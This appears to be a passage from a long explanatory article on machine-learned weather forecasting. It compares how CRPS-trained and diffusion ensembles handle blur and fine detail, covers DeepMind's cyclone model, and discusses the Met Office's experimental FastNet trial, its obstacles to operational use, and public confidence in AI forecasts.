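The first row shows the blurred forecast that scores best on MSE. It has the same average error as the realistic ensemble in the second row, but it gets no credit for spread. The third ensemble is too spread out, and its extra error outweighs its extra credit. The fourth has the right spread but is 6°C too cold.

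Training usually uses very few members, so it needs a "fair" version of the score that corrects for the small number. With two members, this version can give a perfect score even when one forecast is absurd. If the truth is 6°C and the members forecast 6°C and 26°C, the average error and the credit are both 10, so the score is 0. AIFS-CRPS reduces the credit by 2.5% for two members. This raises the score to 0.25, so training pushes the second member towards the truth.

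ECMWF trained the model on ERA5, first on single six-hour steps and then on rollouts of up to 72 hours, and fine-tuned it on operational analyses. According to *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), the model outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times in the medium range.

### Turning noise into weather

Google DeepMind's GenCast uses diffusion, a method also common in image generators. During training, the computer adds random noise to the true next state of the atmosphere. The network learns to recover that state from the noisy version and the two preceding states. To make a forecast, GenCast starts with pure noise and removes it in stages.

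GenCast is trained with a mean squared error loss, as Subich et al. point out, but its forecasts are not averages. In the storm example, the noise at first hides the storm's path, so the network's best guess is a blend of the two possible paths. The model moves only part of the way towards that guess. The remaining noise makes one path look slightly more likely, so the next guess is closer to that path, and by the final stages the forecast contains only one storm.

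These repeated stages make diffusion slow. DeepMind's later method, FGN, is trained with CRPS and runs the network once per step. It makes a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one specialised chip. According to *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, this is eight times faster than GenCast, even though FGN has a larger network and takes six-hour steps instead of 12-hour ones.

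### Does an ensemble make each forecast realistic?

The Met Office says that generating an ensemble of forecasts does not guarantee that each one has a realistic structure. Dunstan and colleagues, however, write that probabilistic training can effectively remove spectral bias, and cite GenCast and AIFS-CRPS. Subich et al. regard sharp forecasts and good ensembles as separate problems.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing ensembles made in different ways. Subich et al. describe an ensemble of 29 separately trained deterministic models, run from varied starting states. Its spread was well calibrated, meaning it matched the size of the errors, but every member was too smooth. Running a blurry model many times does not sharpen it, so the Met Office and Subich et al. are right about ensembles of this kind. But Dunstan and colleagues are describing models trained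 from the outset to produce a range of outcomes.

Even for those models, CRPS does not guarantee realism, because it usually scores each place separately. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) demonstrated this with sine waves in random positions. The score was the same whether or not the forecast waves had the same wavelength as the true ones. When the team split the waves into three ranges of scale and scored each separately, the correct wavelength scored best.

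The network's design can supply some of the missing structure. In each FGN step, the same 32 random numbers influence the whole globe, so the model cannot vary each place independently. DeepMind tested the result by scoring average and maximum values over areas 120 to 3,828 km across. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on the averages and 7.5% on the maximums, even though DeepMind had trained GenCast on whole weather maps and FGN on separate points.

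### Too much detail instead of too little

The power spectra of individual members are the most direct test of these claims. Averaging the members first would bring the blur back.

FGN's members kept their fine detail in 2 m temperature and in humidity at 700 hPa for the full 15 days. In smoother fields, such as 500 hPa geopotential, they had slightly too much fine detail. Lang and colleagues found the same fault in the version of AIFS-CRPS trained with ordinary CRPS. Averaged over 11 starting dates, its single members had more small-scale variation than ERA5 12 hours into the forecast, especially in geopotential.

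Geopotential is vulnerable because so little of its variation is at small scales. Training with CRPS pushes ensemble members to vary by the right total amount at each place, but a large relative error in the fine detail hardly changes that total.

To correct the excess, the team split each field into a smooth part and a remainder, and calculated CRPS for both. The new version's spectra were closer to ERA5's but still differed somewhat at the finest scales. In daily forecasts for 2019, the two versions were almost equally accurate. This is a better trade-off than with FastNet's spherical harmonic loss, which raised RMSE by a few percent. A probabilistic score already rewards realistic members, so correcting their detail need not worsen it.

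ECMWF has since adopted this multi-scale loss in its operational AI ensemble, as Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) report in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*. They also compared twelve losses on the 1° grid that FastNet uses. Ordinary CRPS and a score that treated the whole globe as one object both controlled small-scale variation poorly, and every loss that accounted for scale did better.

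Two of these losses were slightly more successful than the rest at small scales, and both resemble FastNet's changes:

| Addition to CRPS | What it scores | Closest equivalent in FastNet |
|---|---|---|
| Edge CRPS | Differences between neighbouring points | Gradient terms |
| Spectral magnitude CRPS | Strength of each wave, regardless of its position | Amplitude part of the spherical harmonic loss |

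The weight given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as the type of loss. Adding a spectral score helped less without these weights, but with them it gave results very similar to the multi-scale loss. The models compared were small and briefly trained, so larger ones might need less correction.

The evidence supports Dunstan and colleagues on blur, but "spectral bias" also includes too much detail, which probabilistic training alone does not reliably prevent. They suggest that their losses would suit probabilistic models too. The gradient terms and spectral weights could probably be adapted, but applying the full spherical harmonic loss to each member separately would push all the members towards the same blended forecast, because the coherence term rewards each one for matching the truth as closely as possible.

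### DeepMind's hurricane model

Sharp ensemble members can still contain storms that are too weak. GenCast was trained on analyses on a 0.25° grid, about 28 km, which is too coarse to record a hurricane's strongest winds. Its raw forecasts therefore underestimate hurricane intensity, even though diffusion avoids the averaging problem.

In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) solved this by adding better storm data. Their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, uses FGN and CRPS. The team, which included Met Office researchers, trained it on ECMWF's global data and records of nearly 5,000 observed tropical cyclones. The storm records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the global data.

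To combine the two, the team turned the storm records into maps. One map marks the likely position of each storm's centre, and others give its peak wind, central pressure and size within 120 km of the centre. The model forecasts these maps alongside the ordinary weather, and a tracking program converts them back into each storm's path and intensity. The peak wind is therefore a separate output and does not have to appear in the coarse wind map.

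This also makes it possible to average the members without losing the peak. If two members have 60 m/s storms in different places, averaging their wind maps gives two storms of about 30 m/s, while averaging the storms' peak winds gives 60 m/s.

For storms in 2023 and 2024, the team compared the ensemble average with the leading models for each task:

| Forecast | WeatherNext Cyclones | Comparison |
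|---|---|---|
| Position error, 5 days ahead | 230 km | 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble, 335 km for GenCast |
| Peak wind error, 3 days ahead | 1.9 m/s lower | HAFS, a high-resolution US hurricane model |
| CRPS for peak wind | Over 50% lower at many lead times | ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast corrected for weak winds |

The improvement on HAFS was statistically significant for forecasts from half a day to just over three days ahead. The model also forecast rapid intensification better than other individual models. One measure of this, correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses, rose from just under 0.3 to 0.5.

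Physics-based models remain useful for forecasting cyclone intensity. At long lead times, WeatherNext Cyclones was less accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's average of several intensity models. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to that average reduced the error by about 6% overall.

The center's forecasters began using the model during the 2025 Atlantic season. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model helped them predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica. In 2026 DeepMind increased the ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 for each cyclone.

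Alet and colleagues tested the model on storms up to 2025. Their results do not show how much of the gain in intensity comes from probabilistic training, since the storm records also contributed. Other work suggests that a forecast can contain useful information about a storm's strength even when its winds are too weak. ECMWF developed a second AI system that learns and corrects the intensity errors of its AIFS model. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports performance comparable to that of leading operational and AI systems on storms from 2025.

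FastNet's developers could try either method. They suspect that FastNet's 104 km grid is why it made Hurricane Ian's centre too shallow. But Google DeepMind reports that a small version of its own model performs well on a 111 km grid, although it gives no scores for that version.

### Adding AI to a physics-based model

Google's NeuralGCM replaces only part of a physics-based model with a neural network. Its core still solves the equations for large-scale air flow, while the network estimates, for each column of air separately, the effects of processes too small for the grid. The core should create fine detail as the air moves.

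The developers also designed the loss to prevent blurring. According to Subich et al., one part applies MSE only to a smoothed version of the forecast, so it does not penalize misplaced small features. Another part matches the power spectrum at small scales regardless of position. Subich et al. say it is unclear whether the physics or the loss keeps the forecasts sharp.

The results are mixed. In tests by Kasteleyn and colleagues, NeuralGCM stayed sharp by a lenient standard but blurred by a strict one. An ensemble version adds a CRPS for individual waves to the usual CRPS for individual places, which improved the relationships between distant places in its forecasts.

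NeuralGCM is also slower than a pure AI model. Beucler and colleagues attribute the speed of pure AI models partly to long time steps and to forecasting only the variables users need. A model with a physics-based core still has to solve the equations of motion in short steps.

Spectral nudging keeps the whole physics-based model and uses an AI forecast to steer it. At each time step, the computer splits both forecasts into waves and moves the large ones in the physics-based forecast slightly towards the AI forecast:

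$$\alpha_k \leftarrow \alpha_k + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\left(\alpha_k^{\text{AI}} - \alpha_k\right) \quad \text{for } k \le k_c.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ describes the strength and position of a wave with wavenumber $k$, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and $\tau$ sets how gently the correction acts. If $\tau$ is 12 hours, nudging alone would close about 63% of the gap in 12 hours. Waves shorter than the cut-off $k_c$ develop freely. The AI model can therefore correct the position of a large low-pressure trough while the physics-based model produces the sharp front within it.

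Blur in the AI forecast does little harm if it is confined to scales smaller than the cut-off. This helps explain why the Canadian weather service could choose an MSE-trained AI model for its main medium-range system, which Separovic and colleagues designed around spectral nudging. A sharper AI model, such as the version of Canada's GEML trained with the spherical harmonic loss, could steer smaller features.

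Nudging saves no computing time, because the physics-based model still has to run in full. It also passes on any large-scale errors in the AI forecast, so if the AI forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, the nudged model will too, even though the storm's fronts will be realistic.

### One sharp forecast or a set of probabilities?

A forecaster who wants one sharp map could pick a member at random from an ensemble, but that member would be less accurate than a sharpened single forecast. Let $r$ be the correlation between the ensemble average and the truth at one scale, with a true variance of 1. For an ideal ensemble, the expected errors are:

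| Forecast | Formula for MSE | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble average (blurred) | $1-r^2$ | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Average strengthened to full variation | $2-2r$ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| One member at random | $2-2r^2$ | 0.38 | 1.28 |

The second row approximates what the spherical harmonic loss encourages FastNet to produce. It has the lower error of the two sharp forecasts, but it may show two storms where only one can occur. The random member shows weather that could happen, but which of the possible outcomes it shows is a matter of chance.

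The single sharpened forecast therefore suits someone who needs the best estimate of where detail will be and can tolerate some blending. An ensemble member is better for calculations that need a coherent weather map, such as a flood model that follows one storm across several rivers. A nudged physics-based forecast could serve the same purpose with finer detail, but would need much more computing power.

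Even a sharp single forecast is a poor substitute for an ensemble in decisions about risk. If 15 of 50 members show damaging winds over a port, a well-calibrated ensemble puts the risk at about 30%. A single FastNet forecast would show the winds either reaching the port or missing it, but not how likely each outcome was.

Forecasting rare events requires large ensembles. An event with a 1% chance will not appear in any member of a 50-member ensemble about 60% of the time, whereas it will appear in about ten members of a 1,000-member ensemble on average. Alet and colleagues found that ensemble size mattered most when preparing cost little compared with the possible damage. When preparing cost a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, a 1,000-member forecast made seven days ahead was more valuable than a 50-member forecast made five days ahead.

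The Met Office wants to move its forecasts to ensembles, and its *On the path to delivering next generation UK weather forecasts* describes AI as particularly attractive for this because it can produce vast numbers of forecasts with little computing power. The simplest way to build such an ensemble would be to run FastNet repeatedly from slightly different starting states, but the resulting forecasts might stay too similar. Beucler and colleagues note that in some AI models trained on reanalyses, small differences in the starting state do not grow as they would in the real atmosphere.

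## What stands between FastNet and public forecasts?

In late November 2026 FastNet was still experimental. The Met Office was running it in near real time and publishing a daily map beside the Global Model's, with a warning not to use the output commercially or to help make decisions. The Met Office says it is working towards integrating FastNet into its operational workflows, but gives no date.

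### A daily map without scores

The trial was already running in September 2025, when Daub and colleagues described it. FastNet and the Global Model both start from the Global Model's analysis and forecast three days ahead. The September 2025 maps showed sea-level pressure and 10 m wind, and appeared only after the date they covered. The current maps show 2 m temperature and 10 m wind, next to an analysis for comparison.

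The Met Office publishes the maps without scores, and the FastNet papers contain no results from the trial. The Met Office says it is assessing AI forecasts in real time and retrospectively, so it may have scores it hasn't released. The maps are a poor substitute for scores because nobody can see a difference of a few percent in RMSE by eye. One map a day also gives only about 90 in a season, few of which will show a severe storm. The maps leave out 500 hPa geopotential, the quantity on which FastNet did worst against the Global Model in the tests on 2022 data.

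The Met Office would compare FastNet and the Global Model most fairly by scoring both against measurements from weather stations, because scoring them against the Global Model's own analysis would give the Global Model an advantage.

### Why live starting data make a harder test

In the tests on 2022, FastNet had an advantage because its starting data drew on later observations. The live trial removes that advantage, so it is a better guide to how FastNet would perform in public use.

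The Met Office's analysis is also unfamiliar data for FastNet. It comes from a different model than ERA5 does, with different recurring errors and slightly different land heights. If the land at some point is 100 m higher in the Met Office's model than in ERA5, the surface pressure there is about 12 hPa lower. Unless the team corrects for this, FastNet could treat the lower pressure as a change in the weather. Forecasting centres also upgrade their models regularly, so the errors in an operational analysis change over the years.

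ECMWF dealt with this problem in AIFS by fine-tuning the model on operational analyses. Moldovan and colleagues first trained the model on ERA5, then ran all the rollout training on analyses from 2016 to 2022. The previous version had an earlier stage of rollout training on ERA5. Dropping that stage saved computing time, and the new version also forecast better. The team reduced the weight of soil moisture in the loss because it differed too much between the two datasets. The FastNet team could fine-tune on Met Office analyses in the same way, but neither of its two main papers reports trying this.

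AI models may eventually do without an analysis. In November 2026 ECMWF described how it is moving a system that forecasts directly from observations into real-time use. In *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026) warn that such systems would be vulnerable to interruptions and changes in the observing network. All nine work at the Met Office, and their paper is the fullest account of the obstacles the organisation sees to using AI models.

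### What the published tests leave out

The most obvious gap is that FastNet v1.1 doesn't forecast rain. It doesn't forecast snow, cloud or fog either. In *The Met Office's AI boss on models without rain* (Bovenizer, 2025), the organisation's AI chief says of early AI models that left out rain, "that's obviously not going to work in the UK". Every quantity FastNet forecasts is also one of its inputs. AIFS treats rain as an output only, so it can forecast rain without taking the previous six hours' rainfall as an input. FastNet would need a similar change.

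The grid is also too coarse for local forecasts. Its points are 104 km apart, so about 23 of them cover the United Kingdom, and a single point may represent both a city and the hills beside it. Shipway and colleagues say that AI models' accuracy is less well proven at fine scales than at large ones, and that it remains uncertain whether the models can capture local, high-impact weather.

The Met Office is working on both problems. It is developing global and regional UK versions of FastNet, and in July it promised higher resolution for both. Chappell and colleagues built an experimental version that forecasts rain and has a 1.5 km grid over the UK, which would put more than 100,000 points over the country. But it is a different network from v1.1, so good scores for one do not mean the other will forecast well.

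Another obstacle Shipway and colleagues mention is that most AI models produce a forecast only every six hours. FastNet could give the temperature at noon and at 18:00 but miss the warmest part of the afternoon, and a band of rain could cross a town between two steps. Shorter steps would fill these gaps, but a three-day forecast would take 72 one-hour steps instead of 12 six-hour ones, with more chances for errors to build up. Pangu-Weather takes fewer steps by combining versions with different time steps. For example, it can produce a 31-hour forecast in three steps of 24, 6 and 1 hours, instead of 31 one-hour steps.

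FastNet needs to be tested on more severe weather than one hurricane and one winter storm. Shipway and colleagues say that the accuracy of AI models is still uncertain for events outside their training data. Anyone issuing warnings needs to know how many damaging storms FastNet would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. The published results include its errors in strong winds but neither of these counts.

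Even a model that passed all these tests would be hard to put into operation. Shipway and colleagues describe existing forecasting systems as large, complex and highly tuned, with many products depending on them. If the Global Model were replaced, everything that uses its output would have to be adapted or replaced too. FastNet provides 72 quantities every six hours, which is unlikely to be enough for all of those products.

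### How ECMWF put AIFS into operation

AIFS became operational without meeting all of these requirements. ECMWF began running a test version four times a day in October 2023 and released the forecasts as open data. It released the first operational version about 16 months later, on 25 February 2025. Six months after that, it released version 1.1.0 to correct a problem with rain.

| | AIFS 1.1.0 | FastNet v1.1 |
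|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | About 31 km | About 104 km |
| Time step | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Rain, snow and cloud | Yes | No |
| Last year of training data | 2022 | 2020 |
| Fine-tuning on operational analyses | Yes | None reported |
| Forecasts released during the trial | Open data, four times a day | Maps, once a day |

ECMWF's public trial was more useful to outsiders than the Met Office's because they could download its forecasts. A wind-farm operator could compare the AIFS forecasts with its own measurements, but could do little with the Met Office's pictures. Outside researchers can download FastNet v1.1 and run it themselves, but they have to supply the starting data.

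Moldovan and colleagues added new quantities partly for their usefulness: wind at 100 m and sunlight at the surface for renewable energy, and soil moisture for drought forecasting. They also compared rain forecasts with measurements from European weather stations in 2023. The test version forecast light rain too often and daily totals above 10 mm too rarely.

Most of the improvement in upper-air forecasts came from more training data, and Moldovan and colleagues see this as a reason to update AI models often. Newer data might improve FastNet v1.1 too.

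AIFS shows that a centre can put an AI model into operation even if the model still blurs its forecasts and has six-hour steps. But ECMWF still runs its physics-based model, which AIFS needs for its starting analysis. Users who need finer detail or more frequent output can use the physics-based model's forecasts.

### Working alongside physics-based models

The Met Office also intends to keep its physics-based models. Kirstine Dale, its chief AI officer, told AI Magazine (2026) that the future would be "a blended approach that draws on the strengths of both". According to the magazine, Dale does not expect machine learning to replace physics-based models in the foreseeable future. In the July announcement, Dale said performance must be "clearly demonstrated across a range of use cases and scenarios" before the Met Office makes operational changes.

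The aim of using FastNet in a blend predates the new loss functions. In *AI crucial to tackling environmental challenges* (2024), the Met Office wrote that the partnership's ultimate goal was to make FastNet operational so that meteorologists could combine it with physics-based forecasts for the UK.

Shipway and colleagues set out several ways to do this, and three of them could suit FastNet:

- **Steering.** FastNet could guide a physics-based model through spectral nudging.
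- **Supplying the edges.** A physics-based UK model needs to know what weather is arriving from outside its area, and FastNet could provide this.
- **Adding members.** FastNet's forecasts could join a physics-based ensemble to give a wider range of possible outcomes.

The choice affects how much the new loss functions matter. Steering would leave most of the restored detail unused and make any weakness in FastNet's 500 hPa geopotential matter more. The restored detail would be valuable in an ensemble. Shipway and colleagues think that combining large-scale AI forecasts with fine-scale physics may be the best approach for weather. They also suggest that mixed ensembles could reduce the risk of AI models failing in unprecedented conditions.

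Much of FastNet's appeal is the computing power it could save. According to Shipway and colleagues, halving the grid spacing of a physics-based model takes about eight times the computing power, because the model has four times as many columns of air and needs time steps half as long. If FastNet took over some of the global forecasting, the Met Office could use more of its supercomputer time for detailed forecasts over the UK.

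### What forecasters would do with it

Meteorologists already choose between models that disagree. The Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?* explains that they compare forecasts from several centres, including ECMWF and the US and German weather services, and adjust the forecast when the weather starts to differ from it. For example, if fog forms overnight, the sun has to clear it before warming the air, so the day may be cooler than the models predicted.

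FastNet could become one more forecast for forecasters to compare. The Met Office says in its general article on AI that meteorologists will continue to validate model output, judge uncertainty and give guidance. Interpreting AI forecasts is harder than interpreting physics-based ones, and the Met Office is developing ways to do so. A forecaster who doubts a physics-based forecast can examine the processes that produced it, such as evaporation or the heat released by condensation, but FastNet's internal numbers don't correspond to such processes.

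None of the published FastNet tests involved forecasters using the model in their work. Researchers could run such a test by giving one group of forecasters FastNet's maps along with the usual forecasts, giving another group only the usual forecasts, and comparing the warnings each group would have issued.

### Public confidence in AI forecasts

A reliable model is of little use if people ignore its forecasts. In August 2026 the Met Office announced the results of a survey, led by its science fellow Edward Pope, of more than 6,000 UK adults. According to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, respondents rated their confidence in using each type of forecast for everyday and high-stakes decisions, and how accurate they thought each type was, or would be, for daily and severe weather.

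The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* also gives the share of people who didn't know. The figures for people who were "very confident", which are the most quotable, appear in TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* but in neither of the Met Office's summaries.

| Response | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts | Reported by |
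|---|---|---|---|
| Confident using them for decisions | About 80% | About 40% | Met Office |
| Think they are, or would be, accurate | About 78% | About 45% | Met Office |
| Don't know how accurate they are | Under 1% | About 20% | Met Office |
| "Very confident" | 30% | 11% | TechRadar |

TechRadar also gives higher totals for confident respondents (87.7% and 49.4%) without explaining how they relate to the Met Office's 80% and 40%. TechRadar's figures may cover a different question or group the answers differently. The gap is about 40 percentage points in both sets of figures. Fewer than a third of respondents were very confident even in the forecasts they already use.

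People who answered "don't know" account for part of the 33-point gap in perceived accuracy. Among those who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate and about 79% expected physics-based ones to be, a gap of about 23 points. Pope calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", since people have decades of experience with physics-based forecasts and almost none with AI ones.

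The respondents were therefore judging an idea, so their scores, high or low, are not evidence of whether FastNet is reliable. Confidence still matters for safety. After a red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area knew about it and that 97% of those took action, or about 93% of everyone there. If a switch to AI made people less willing to act on warnings, a more accurate forecast could protect fewer of them.

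### Can realistic forecasts earn trust?

Physical realism can make a forecast more useful. Stronger, more accurate forecast winds could improve warnings, and smoother pressure fields are safer to use in further calculations. But if a forecast puts a realistic storm in the wrong place, forecasters may still warn the wrong town.

Realism probably has little direct effect on public confidence, because most people see a temperature, a rain symbol or a warning rather than a map of the wind at 850 hPa. They are more likely to notice whether it rained when rain was forecast. Pope expects confidence in AI forecasts to take time to build, and the Met Office plans to repeat the survey.

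Forecasters do see the maps, and extra sharpness could mislead them. The Met Office says that blur can mask errors, but blur also indicates uncertainty. With the new loss, a five-day forecast can look nearly as detailed as a one-day forecast, even though it is much more likely to put a storm in the wrong place. Before relying on that detail, forecasters would need to know how often it is right at each lead time. The Met Office could work this out from the forecasts it has been making every day.
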